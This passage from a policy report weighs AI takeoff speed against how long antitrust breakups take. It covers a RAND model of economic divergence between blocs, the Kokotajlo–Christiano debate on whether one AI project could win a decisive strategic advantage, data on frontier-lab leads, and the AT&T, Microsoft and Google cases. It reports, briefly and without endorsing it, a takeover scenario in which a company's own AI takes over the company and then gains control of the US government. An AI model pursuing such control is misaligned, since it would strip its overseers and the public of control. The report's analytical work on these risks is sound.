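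Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, before any separation law or antitrust case could finish. But doubling the pace of progress leaves less time for a breakup even if the acceleration never compounds. If Anthropic were three years from automating its own research at the old pace, it would now be 18 months away. And if a remedy took six years from filing to a changed market, AI would advance as much in that time as it would have in twelve years at the old pace.

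## Whether a leader's advantage widens or closes

The calculations so far assume a fixed calendar lead of a few months and work out what a surge would turn it into. But real leads also grow and shrink. Rivals copy, hire and buy chips, and Whitfill thinks they could even use the leader's newest model to build the next one. The leader can spend what its lead earns on getting further ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) models both effects together to see which is stronger.

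Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, uses "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance in any relevant period without a large outside shock. The term describes economic capacity and is weaker than Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", because a country could be far richer than all others without being able to take over the world.

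### Two blocs and three gaps

The RAND model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap x is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap z is how much more of the leader's work AI does. The hardware gap h is how many more chips and data centres the leader has to run it on. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.7 means roughly twofold and 4.6 means a hundredfold. The gaps change over time as follows:

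dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

Here y is the income gap, a weighted average of the gap in ordinary capital (weight 0.3) and the sum x + z (weight 0.7). When hardware runs short, h replaces z.

| Symbol | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
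| λh | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves the leader's technology, through data and experience | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |

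Better technology leads to wider use, wider use improves the technology, and the extra income pays for more hardware. The head start widens the leader's gap in all three for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. At the top of its range, a 24-month head start makes the leader about seven times as good on each.

The most important number is λx, the rate at which a technology gap grows or shrinks when left alone. If λx is negative, the gap shrinks because knowledge spreads and followers catch up. At −0.14, half of the gap disappears in about five years. If λx is positive, the gap grows because better AI helps its owner build still better AI. At 0.5, the top of the range, the gap doubles about every 17 months. The gap is a logarithm, so each doubling squares the ratio between leader and follower, and a twofold lead becomes fourfold and then sixteenfold.

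A gap can also widen when λx is negative. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only if

λx·λz > β·ρ.

The left side measures how fast the two gaps shrink on their own, and the right side measures how strongly technology and deployment reinforce each other. If λx is −0.15 and λz is −0.2, the left side is 0.03. If β and ρ are both 0.15, the right side is 0.0225 and the gaps close. If both are 0.2, the right side is 0.04 and the gaps widen slowly, doubling in about 26 years.

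If hardware is scarce, deployment can grow only as fast as the hardware supply, and the leader's income matters more because it pays for that hardware. When investment responds quickly, the gaps close only if λx·(λh + μ) > β·μ.

If λx is positive, neither condition can be met, because the left side of each is zero or negative within Sytsma's ranges and the right side cannot fall below zero. So in this model a self-reinforcing technology gap always widens, whatever happens to deployment and hardware.

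### What the simulations produce

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the parameters at random from their ranges. In half of the simulations, investment adjusts quickly to differences in productivity, and in the other half it lags.

| Head start | Gaps close, fast investment | Gaps close, slow investment | Hundredfold income gap, fast investment | Hundredfold income gap, slow investment |
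|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

In about a fifth of the runs, the follower catches up. In about half, the leader ends up at least a hundred times as rich, which requires it to grow roughly 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. The remaining 28% count as diverging, but the leader in those runs is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

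Making the head start eight times as long barely changes the share of runs in which the gaps close. It makes the extreme outcome more common because the gaps are larger when the feedback becomes dominant. If this carries over to companies, a remedy that only shortened the leader's head start would gain time but not change whether the gap widens or closes.

Of the 2,024 runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) have a positive λx, meaning that technology is self-reinforcing. That share depends partly on how often Sytsma's method draws a positive value. It draws λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five runs in eight get a positive value, and all of those diverge. A fairer comparison is the rate at which each group reaches a hundredfold gap, which is about 78% for runs with a positive λx and about 5% for the rest. If only one run in ten had a positive λx and these rates stayed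 the same, self-reinforcing technology would account for about 60% of the hundredfold gaps.

So the simulations give good reason to care about the sign of λx, but they don't say how likely a positive sign is. Sytsma derives the upper limit from Eth and Davidson's work on software progress:

1. Software efficiency has been doubling about every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms.
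2. Automating AI research makes this four times as fast, which adds 4.2 a year.
3. Half of software progress counts towards the quality of a bloc's technology, which leaves 2.1.
4. Followers copy three-quarters of the gain, which leaves about 0.5.

The last two steps are simplifying assumptions. If followers copied only half of the gain, the limit would be about 1, and if they copied all of it, there would be no self-reinforcing gap.

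Among the runs with a negative λx, 82 still reach a hundredfold gap. In 80 of them, the leader spends its extra income on hardware, uses the hardware to deploy more AI, and learns from the deployment. In the other two, the loop between technology and deployment produces the gap without reinvestment. This is rare because growing deployment soon runs into a shortage of hardware.

### When a follower tries to stop the divergence

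Sytsma also tests whether a follower can still prevent a hundredfold gap if it acts when the leader's income is already five times the follower's. The more forceful of two strategies, "full-stack denial", combines controls on the leader's supply of advanced chips with measures that slow its building of data centres. The medium version lowers λx by 0.04, cuts β and μ by a fifth, increases the effect of hardware shortages and makes the hardware gap decay faster. The changes are half as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version.

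| Strength of denial | Extreme gap prevented, self-reinforcing technology | Average delay if not prevented | Extreme gap prevented, no self-reinforcement | Average delay if not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
| Medium | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
| Strong | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |

The other strategy, "ecosystem containment", is meant to keep the leader's AI out of third countries through technical standards and procurement rules. It prevents the extreme gap in fewer than 1% of the self-reinforcing cases and in 10% to 19% of the others.

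Most of these measures restrict the leader's deployment and hardware, but a positive λx widens the technology gap even if deployment and hardware contribute nothing. If λx is negative, divergence depends on a chain from income to hardware to deployment and back to technology. Denial weakens several links in that chain at once, and only has to weaken them until the forces that close the gap are stronger.

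Denial also lowers λx, but only slightly. Considering the technology gap alone, a fivefold gap with λx at 0.5 reaches a hundredfold in about 2.1 years. Strong denial lowers λx to 0.44, which delays this to 2.4 years. With λx at 0.1, reaching a hundredfold takes more than ten years, and strong denial extends that to 26. Strong denial makes λx negative only if λx started below 0.06, and such values make up 12% of the positive range. It prevents the extreme gap in a similar share of cases, 11.5%, though the two figures may be this close partly by luck.

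The success rate is therefore low partly because Sytsma assumed only a small change in λx. Making the leader's technology much easier to copy would lower λx directly, but none of the tested policies does this. Acting earlier also helps. Strong denial prevents about 25% of the self-reinforcing cases if the follower starts closer to the leader. The 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs, too few to treat it as precise.

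### What carries over from blocs to companies

The RAND model describes rival economies, and its interventions are actions a hostile power might take against the leader. In a breakup, the leading country's government splits up its own companies, which changes who controls the country's chips but not the supply. Competing companies in one country also hire from the same pool of researchers and buy from the same chip designers, so knowledge probably spreads between them faster than between blocs, which would push λx down.

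Sytsma assumes that markets within each bloc are competitive, so no firm in the model can overcharge a rival for compute or refuse to supply it. The model therefore leaves out the problem that separation is supposed to solve.

An integrated company that spends its cloud profits on chips for its own lab resembles a bloc that turns income into hardware, so separating the two businesses would probably lower μ. If hardware is scarce, λx is −0.1, λh is −0.15 and β is 0.5, the gaps widen when μ is 0.05 but close when it is 0.02. If λx were +0.1 instead, no reduction in μ could make them close. On this reading, breaking the link between profits and chips can reverse a gap that grows through investment, but not one that grows because AI is improving itself.

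Several other assumptions limit how literally to take the results:

- Most of the ranges are rough. Sytsma bases λz on how quickly smartphones spread and λh on how long chip factories and data centres take to build, but has no precedent for β or ρ.
- AI can replace human labour completely, and each AI worker is between 1 and 16 times as productive as a person. If people remain necessary, extra AI adds less to output at first and income gaps open more slowly. Sytsma finds that this would not necessarily prevent a decisive advantage.
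- The feedbacks keep the same strength throughout. If catching up became easier as the gap grew, a widening gap could settle at a very large but finite size.
- The AI systems do what their owners want.

The self-reinforcing runs take about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold income gap, which is slow compared with forecasts of a software surge, in which years of progress happen in a few months. Ten years could be enough time to finish a breakup, but in these runs a breakup that affected only investment would not stop the gap from widening.

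### A gradual takeoff and a hoarded lead

More than five years before *AI 2027* came out, its co-author Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one group could come out on top without any sudden jump in AI. He accepted Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would gain the ability to take over the world, though he did not predict that it would use that ability.

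Military technology has changed so fast since the Industrial Revolution that he thinks a country 30 years ahead of all the others could have beaten them all. For example, he thinks the Germany of 1939 would probably have defeated the whole world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years would give the same advantage, and technology companies often have leads of that size.

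Kokotajlo then explains how a project could build such a lead without doing more research than the rest of the world. Suppose the leading lab produces 10 new ideas a month and keeps them secret, its closest rival produces 8 and does the same, and everyone else together publishes 100. The leader gains 110 ideas a month and the rival 108. After a year the leader is 24 ideas further ahead, even though it produces less than a tenth of all new ideas.

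Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research during a takeoff, since they depend on people and institutions. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States. He also thinks investors would support a lab that sold little, noting that DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year when he wrote. In the takeoff he imagines, the leading companies "go quiet" early on, using public research while keeping their own results secret.

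He compares a six-month lead late in the takeoff with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but that range looks too high. At 10 to 100 times the pace, a six-month lead would equal 5 to 50 years, and progress would have to be at least 60 times faster for it to reach 30 years. He also moves from comparing countries to comparing companies, and a company that is 30 years ahead in AI research doesn't have an army 30 years ahead of everyone else's.

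#### The mistake Kokotajlo found

In a later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of the argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. In the example above, the rival needs about a week to gain 24 ideas. If public research speeds up tenfold and the two labs' own discoveries don't, the leader is still 24 ideas ahead, but the rival can gain that many in less than a day.

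Kokotajlo compares the labs to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car reaches each point three seconds after the first. This represents the case where every lab keeps everything secret, and it matches the earlier result that a calendar lead of c months becomes a capability gap of gc. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance between them grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks a lot.

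The earlier formula can include this wind. Suppose a share u of the leader's extra progress reaches the rival at once. Until the rival reaches the threshold for automated research itself, it moves at 1 + u(g − 1) times the old pace. The capability gap when it gets there is

gap = gc / (1 + u(g − 1)).

With a three-month lead and a tenfold speed-up, the results are as follows.

| Share of extra progress that rivals get at once | Calendar lead afterwards | Capability gap afterwards |
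|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 30 months |
| 10% | 1.6 months | 16 months |
| 50% | 17 days | 5.5 months |
| 90% | 10 days | 3.3 months |

If a tenth of the leader's extra progress gets out immediately, the gap is about half as large as it would be if none did. A lab's secrecy is therefore one of the main things to find out about it during a surge, and changing who owns its cloud supplier would not reveal or reduce that secrecy. The estimate of half overstates how much leaks help a rival, because they take time to arrive and the rival needs engineers and chips to use them.

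#### What remains of the argument

Kokotajlo concluded that leads shrink automatically as general progress speeds up, unless the leading project produces a large part of that progress. He still thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a fast-moving world and that a lab could plausibly have one. He also thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company. The formula above gives only weak support for this. If 70% of the extra progress is shared, a three-month lead grows to about four months. A company in that position would need a longer initial lead or some other way to turn a small advantage into power.

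Christiano's main objection to the original argument was that a project that sells its technology can buy more chips and more of what others have invented, so a project that hoards its technology falls behind unless it already has a large share of the world's resources. Kokotajlo's reply, that investors might pay for a few years of secrecy, is strongest if the takeoff is short. It would also work better for a government project, since a government can tax growing companies.

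Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a company that gained control of the United States government through technologically enhanced lobbying and activism, rather than one that went to war with it. He thought this would probably happen after the company's own AI had taken over the company. This makes the size of the lead less decisive, because winning over a government might take a much smaller advantage than defeating it.

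Rivals could also pool their research against the leader. Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder than an ordinary trade embargo because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking to each other. Christiano thinks it depends more on computing, energy and data, which a broad group of companies and countries could combine through trade. Spending on AI data centres has grown since 2019, which seems to support Christiano on the importance of compute, though not necessarily on how easily rivals would cooperate.

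A reader of the review asked whether a leader's ability to dominate might depend on its lead in ideas instead of its lead in time. Kokotajlo replied "maybe" and thought a better model might use ideas. If the reader is right, part of the original argument still holds, because the lead in ideas can keep growing while the lead in time shrinks. A rival ten days behind may be unable to defend itself if the leader can do enough damage in that time.

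### How far apart the labs are now

Evidence from released models suggests that leads are small and change hands often. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead in turn by June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

The figures for single models understate how long one company can stay ahead, because the next leading model sometimes came from the same lab. By Epoch's dates and scores, OpenAI led for seven months, from the release of o3 in April 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November. However, Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error.

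In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points represent roughly four months of progress. But on 17 November, eight days after Fable's release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. The four-month gap was between Fable and an older OpenAI model, and OpenAI closed it within days because its next model was almost ready.

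A second index, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), gives a slightly different order, with GPT-6.2 Astra in second place. Neither ranking suggests that one American lab was pulling steadily away from the others.

#### Models that anyone can download

The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is a useful upper limit on how long a leader keeps an ability to itself. Once an open model matches the leader's, every company with enough chips can run it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) give these estimates of the lag:

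| What the comparison covers | Date published | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch's index | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General capability, Epoch's index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, the British government's AI institute | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

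The later figures are larger, but they come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap is growing. In cybersecurity, the British institute found that open models were catching up. On the general index, Epoch AI reports in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the gap widened slightly between October 2025 and the spring.

The general figure also shows how a gap can look larger in points than in time. Epoch AI puts the average lag in early 2026 at four months and 8 points, but at the longer trend of 14 points a year, 8 points would be seven months of progress. The two figures are consistent if the frontier was moving at about 24 points a year in that period, 1.7 times the trend. The earlier formula predicts this combination of a seven-month capability gap and a four-month calendar lead when the leaders speed up. The evidence is only suggestive, since frontier scores rise in jumps and a few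 releases can change the average.

Chinese models as a group are further behind. Epoch AI found that they have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This is the closest comparison to Sytsma's two blocs, and the lag went up and down over three years without clearly widening or closing.

#### Whether the data show the sign

In principle, these measurements could show whether λx is positive. If the open-weight lag went from 3 months to 4 in the seven months between Epoch's reports, it grew at a rate of about 0.5 a year, the top of Sytsma's range. But both numbers are rounded averages, so the lag could have gone from 3.4 to 3.6 months, a rate of 0.1, or from 2.6 to 4.4, a rate of 0.9. A lag in months is also not quite the same as the technology gap in the equations, and open-weight developers may fall behind for other reasons, such as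 a shortage of chips.

The frequent changes in which American lab leads are better evidence that the lead was not compounding, at least until mid-2026. They happened while AI was at most doubling the speed of research. With a twofold speed-up and a lead of a few weeks, even a lab that shared nothing would gain only a few more weeks of capability, too little to stop a rival's next release from overtaking it.

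These figures cover only models that companies released or let others test, so they would miss a leader that kept its best system for its own research. To know whether the gap was widening, a government would need the date on which each lab first had a given ability internally, and public rankings don't include those dates.

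## How long a breakup takes, from lawsuit to changed market

The evidence from antitrust history on how long remedies take is firmer than any evidence on takeoff speed. The US government's breakup of AT&T, the telephone monopoly, took just over nine years from lawsuit to separation. Since then, courts have found that Microsoft (once) and Google (twice) broke the law to gain or keep a monopoly, but neither company has been broken up.

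A breakup through the courts has six stages. An agency investigates and then sues. A court decides at trial whether the company broke the law, and usually holds separate proceedings on the remedy. The losing side appeals. If the order survives, the company has to divide its staff, contracts and software between the new owners. Only then can rivals start winning customers under the new conditions.

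The table gives the dates of these stages for four cases, with the number of years since the government sued in brackets. The Google search dates up to September 2025 come from Judge Amit Mehta's remedy decision, *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

| Stage | AT&T | Microsoft | Google search | Google advertising technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government sues | Nov 1974 | May 1998 | Oct 2020 | Jan 2023 |
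| Trial begins | Jan 1981 (6.2) | Oct 1998 (0.4) | Sept 2023 (2.9) | Sept 2024 (1.6) |
| Court finds a violation | None, settled Jan 1982 (7.1) | Apr 2000 (1.9) | Aug 2024 (3.8) | Apr 2025 (2.2) |
| Trial court decides the remedy | Aug 1982, breakup (7.8) | June 2000, breakup (2.1) | Sept 2025, no breakup (4.9) | Sept 2026, no breakup (3.6) |
| Appeal ends | Feb 1983 (8.3) | June 2001, breakup reversed (3.1) | Pending (more than 6) | Pending |
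| Ownership changes | Jan 1984 (9.1) | Never | Not ordered | Not ordered |

Investigations before a lawsuit add to these figures. The Justice Department announced a review of the big online platforms in July 2019, 15 months before it sued Google over search.

AT&T's case took more than six years to reach trial. The company then settled, agreeing to give up its local telephone companies, and took almost two more years to carry out the split. Rivals such as MCI already sold long-distance service, but the local companies didn't give most customers equally easy access to them until about 1986. By the Federal Communications Commission's figures, AT&T had about 90% of long-distance revenue in 1984, 65% in 1990 and just over half in 1995. The commission stopped regulating it as a dominant carrier that year, 21 years after the lawsuit.

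Microsoft's case moved fastest, partly because the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, held no hearing on the remedy. He ordered the company to split its Windows business from its applications, and gave it four months to submit a plan and twelve months after the appeals to carry it out. A year later the appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly but threw out the breakup, in part because Jackson had skipped that hearing, had not adequately explained his order, and had talked to reporters about the case. The Justice Department then stopped seeking a breakup. The judges in both Google cases held full remedy hearings, and the remedy stage took 13 months in the search case and more than 16 in the advertising case.

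These cases allow a rough estimate of how quickly a litigated breakup could happen now. Google's advertising case took 3.6 years to reach a remedy ruling, Microsoft's appeal took about a year, and Jackson's order allowed another year for the split, for a total of about 5.7 years. A suit filed in December 2026 would separate the firms in about August 2032, if the judge ordered a breakup and the appeals court agreed. An investigation as long as the one before the search case would bring the total to almost seven years, not counting the time rivals would need to gain customers. Six years is therefore a fairly optimistic figure for the remedy lag L.

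The older breakup of Standard Oil was a little quicker, taking five years from the government's lawsuit in November 1906 to the company's dissolution in December 1911. Standard Oil was a holding company whose subsidiaries already ran as separate businesses, so it could split by giving their shares to its own shareholders. It did this about six months after losing in the Supreme Court. A cloud company and its in-house AI lab share engineers, data centres and software, so separating them would take longer.

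Even conduct rules take time to have any effect. Mehta issued his final judgment in the search case in December 2025, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025), and set its term at six years. Ten months later, Google and the government were still arguing in his court over how to carry it out, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Both sides have also appealed, and they have asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. In a separate suit in New York, publishers are trying to stop Google's appeal in the advertising case from delaying their trial.

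### How AI changed the Google cases

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly through exclusive contracts that made it the default search engine on most phones and browsers. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell Chrome and stop paying for default placement. It also wanted an order that could force Google to sell Android if competition had not recovered after five years. That sale could not have begun until late 2030, more than ten years after the department sued.

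Mehta refused all three requests. He banned exclusive contracts, including those for Google's Gemini chatbot, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors.

No witness at the 2023 trial testified that chatbots were a near-term threat to search engines, although ChatGPT had been available for most of a year. When the remedies hearing opened 17 months after the trial ended, the first witness described chatbots as an emerging competitor. Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". He also complained that he had to "gaze into a crystal ball", which was "not exactly a judge's forte".

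Many people concluded that AI had rescued Google from a breakup. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) is typical. But Mehta gave other reasons for letting Google keep Chrome:

- The 2001 Microsoft ruling requires strong evidence that illegal conduct, rather than a better product, produced the monopoly before a court breaks up a company. Mehta thought Google's quality and investment explained too much of its success.
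- Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal contracts, and more than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, the only market in the case.
- Chrome depends on Google's servers, security systems and engineers. Mehta expected a sale to be "incredibly messy and highly risky" and to leave users with a worse browser.
- The government had not shown that milder remedies would fail.

Even the government's own economist estimated that selling Chrome would move only 7% of the market from Google to its rivals.

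AI mattered more in the decision on payments. The same economist thought a ban could move 31% of searches to competitors, but Mehta found the estimate too speculative. He accepted that a ban might open the market, but he feared it would hurt companies that depend partly on Google's money, such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. He said letting the payments continue was "more palatable" than it would have been at the end of the trial, because AI companies had raised hundreds of billions of dollars and were better placed to challenge Google than almost any search company had been in decades. He also did not want to handicap Google in competing with them. He is prepared to reconsider a ban if competition does not recover.

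The prospect of competition from AI led Mehta to soften the remedy even though Google still had its monopoly. No rival had taken share from Google, and as far as he knew, Microsoft had gained none from adding AI to its Bing search engine.

The advertising case followed a similar course. The government wanted Google to sell its ad exchange and the software publishers use to manage their advertising space. Judge Leonie Brinkema refused, calling divestiture "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), Brinkema thought a breakup too complex and expected data sharing and compatibility with rival systems to achieve the same thing. She also thought AI might disrupt online display advertising, though she acknowledged that it had made less headway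 there than in search. Her conduct rules will last six years instead of the fifteen the government wanted.

Brinkema also criticised the government for not having a buyer. Interested companies had testified that they could not commit to a purchase before examining the business, which is normal in any large acquisition. An AI breakup could also lack a buyer, because few companies could afford Amazon's cloud business, and most of those are the kind of firm a breakup is meant to weaken. Giving shares in the new company to existing shareholders, as AT&T did, avoids the need for a buyer.

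Two critics interviewed in Hendrix (2026), *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, disagree about who is to blame for Google avoiding a breakup. Barry Lynn, who directs the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, accused the judges of cowardice. Lynn said each had to decide alone what to do with an enormous corporation, surrounded by an echo chamber that Google had created in elite debate. Mihir Kshirsagar, who leads a technology policy clinic at Princeton, puts more of the blame on the enforcers, saying they concentrated on proving that Google was a monopolist and did not bring enough engineers to answer its claim that separation was close to impossible. Kshirsagar also asks why separating the advertising business should take so long if AI is as good at rewriting software as Google claims in its marketing.

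Kshirsagar's reading fits the search opinion better than Lynn's. Mehta relied on technical testimony that rebuilding the infrastructure behind Chrome would be "hard, if not impossible", and the government's answer did not convince him. Better engineering evidence might have changed his mind on that point. It would not have overcome his objection that Google's lawful success explained much of its dominance, because there he was applying a test that binds his court. Lynn's explanation is harder to check because it concerns the judges' motives.

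Lynn also thinks the lawsuits restrained Google before any remedy, by keeping it from making disruptive acquisitions. If so, a case has some of its effect well before the end of L. Investors do not seem to think the restraint was severe. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that the stock of Google's parent company rose 45% in the year after Mehta's ruling.

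By September 2026 the government had failed in all three of its recent attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The third was the Federal Trade Commission's case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC sued in December 2020 and lost in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had to prove Meta was currently a monopolist and had failed to do so, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. The FTC's 2023 case against Amazon and the Justice Department's 2024 case against Apple have not yet gone to trial.

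Fast technical change can therefore either shorten or lengthen the remedy lag. AI that rewrites software well could shorten the divestiture stage, perhaps from a year or two to some months. But fast change also alters the market while the case is running, which gives a judge more reasons to wait. If AI advances twice as fast as before, a gap like the 17 months between the trial and the remedies hearing in the search case would contain almost three years of progress at the old pace. An AI lab that pulled ahead during that time would have a good argument that its lead came from research, and the test that protected Chrome from divestiture would protect the lab too.

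### Acting afterwards or in advance

Baer, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Wheeler conclude that after-the-fact enforcement is too slow to keep pace with technology markets. A year earlier, they had used Mehta's ruling to call for a forward-looking competition policy for AI.

The four cases support their complaint about speed. Google's search case began more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and it is still on appeal. A remedy can also arrive after the market has changed. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues that the data sharing Judge Mehta ordered helps companies build a kind of search engine that no firm is now likely to build.

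That slowness does not prove that a rule made in advance would work better. Howell (2026), in *Ex Ante Digital Regulation*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, warns that laws of this kind can bring short-term gains at a long-term cost to innovation. The lobby group CCIA, whose members include Google and Amazon, makes a related point about timing. In October 2020 a House committee report described the largest platforms as entrenched, and CCIA's *The Case Against Outdated AICOA Bill Has Only Gotten Stronger* (2026) treats that diagnosis as out of date. (AICOA, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would restrict how large platforms favour their own products.)

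CCIA has an obvious interest in the answer, and Mehta's findings contradict it for search, where Google was as dominant in 2025 as before. But the search case also provides the best evidence for the worry about errors. If no expert at a ten-week trial in late 2023 saw chatbots as a near-term threat to Google, a legislature writing rules that year would probably have missed the threat too. A separation law passed in 2021 might have covered search engines, app stores and online shops but left out the link between cloud computing and AI models.

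Mistakes in a statute can also last. Congress created the Glass-Steagall barriers between commercial and investment banks in 1933 and did not fully repeal them until 1999, although regulators had already loosened them. A court can revise its own order much sooner, as Mehta offered to do on payments.

Lambert, a law professor, compares lawsuits and fixed rules with a middle course, continuing oversight by an agency, which Britain chose with its Digital Markets Unit. Such an agency can change a company's obligations when the market changes, without a new trial or a new law. It can also get the obligations wrong more often, and it needs staff who understand the industry.

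### Quicker routes

A few routes are much faster than a monopoly suit. The table gives a fast documented example of each.

| Route | Example | Time taken | Condition it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute with a deadline | Glass-Steagall, 1933 | 12 months from signature to separation | A financial collapse that discredited the industry |
| Statute aimed at one company | TikTok law, 2024 | 7 weeks to pass, then 21 months to change owners | Bipartisan fear of a foreign adversary |
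| Challenge to a pending merger | Nvidia's bid for Arm, 2021–22 | 10 weeks from lawsuit to abandonment | An agency willing to sue before the deal closed |
| Interim order | Italy's order to Meta, December 2025 | About 4 weeks from the start of the interim procedure | Evidence of urgent harm to competition |

The twelve months for Glass-Steagall don't include the politics of passing it. Senator Carter Glass introduced an early version of the bill in 1930. Congress passed the final law in June 1933, more than three and a half years after the 1929 crash, when thousands of banks had failed and President Roosevelt had closed the rest for a week in March. Democrats controlled Congress and the White House, and the new head of Chase, one of the largest banks, had publicly supported separation. Banks then had a year to choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities. J.P. Morgan kept its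 deposits, and some of its partners left in 1935 to found Morgan Stanley.

A deadline in a statute does not guarantee a fast breakup, either. In 1935 Congress ordered large electricity and gas holding companies to shed businesses that did not form a coherent system. The companies fought the law, the Supreme Court upheld the breakup provisions only in 1946, and the reorganisations ran into the 1950s. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying their own goods and gave them until May 1908 to comply. A year after that deadline, the Supreme Court read the law so narrowly that a railroad could own shares in a mining company and still carry its coal.

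The TikTok law is the nearest modern precedent. It required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to sell the app within 270 days or lose access to the American market. Congress passed it in April 2024, seven weeks after its sponsors introduced it, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, two days before the deadline. President Trump then declined to enforce it for a year while negotiating a deal, which closed in January 2026. Even with that delay, the app changed hands less than two years after the bill was introduced. The target was a foreign company with few allies in Washington, and American firms such as Oracle stood to gain from the sale.

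The Ending Platform Monopolies Act had no comparable emergency behind it. Its sponsors introduced it in June 2021, and the House Judiciary Committee passed it in two weeks, by 21 votes to 20, but House leaders never brought it to a vote of the full chamber. To become law, Jayapal's AI framework would need much wider support, or an event as alarming as the bank failures of 1933.

Blocking a merger is faster because nobody has to take a company apart. In September 2020 Nvidia announced that it would buy Arm, whose chip designs run most of the world's phones. The FTC sued in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned the purchase ten weeks later. The review before the lawsuit took almost fifteen months, but Arm stayed independent throughout. Judges are also more comfortable undoing an acquisition than splitting a company that grew from within, and Mehta cited that difference when he refused to order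 the sale of Chrome. So merger control is suited to an AI company that enters a new layer of the stack by buying another company, but not to one like Google that built its own.

Interim orders are the fastest route, but they only restrict a company's conduct while a case continues. In November 2025 Italy's competition authority began an urgent procedure over new WhatsApp terms that would have shut rival AI chatbots out of the service. About four weeks later it ordered Meta to suspend the terms. In 2019 the European Commission took less than four months to order the chipmaker Broadcom to stop enforcing exclusive contracts, its first interim order in 18 years. American courts can issue preliminary injunctions if the plaintiff shows that it will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair.

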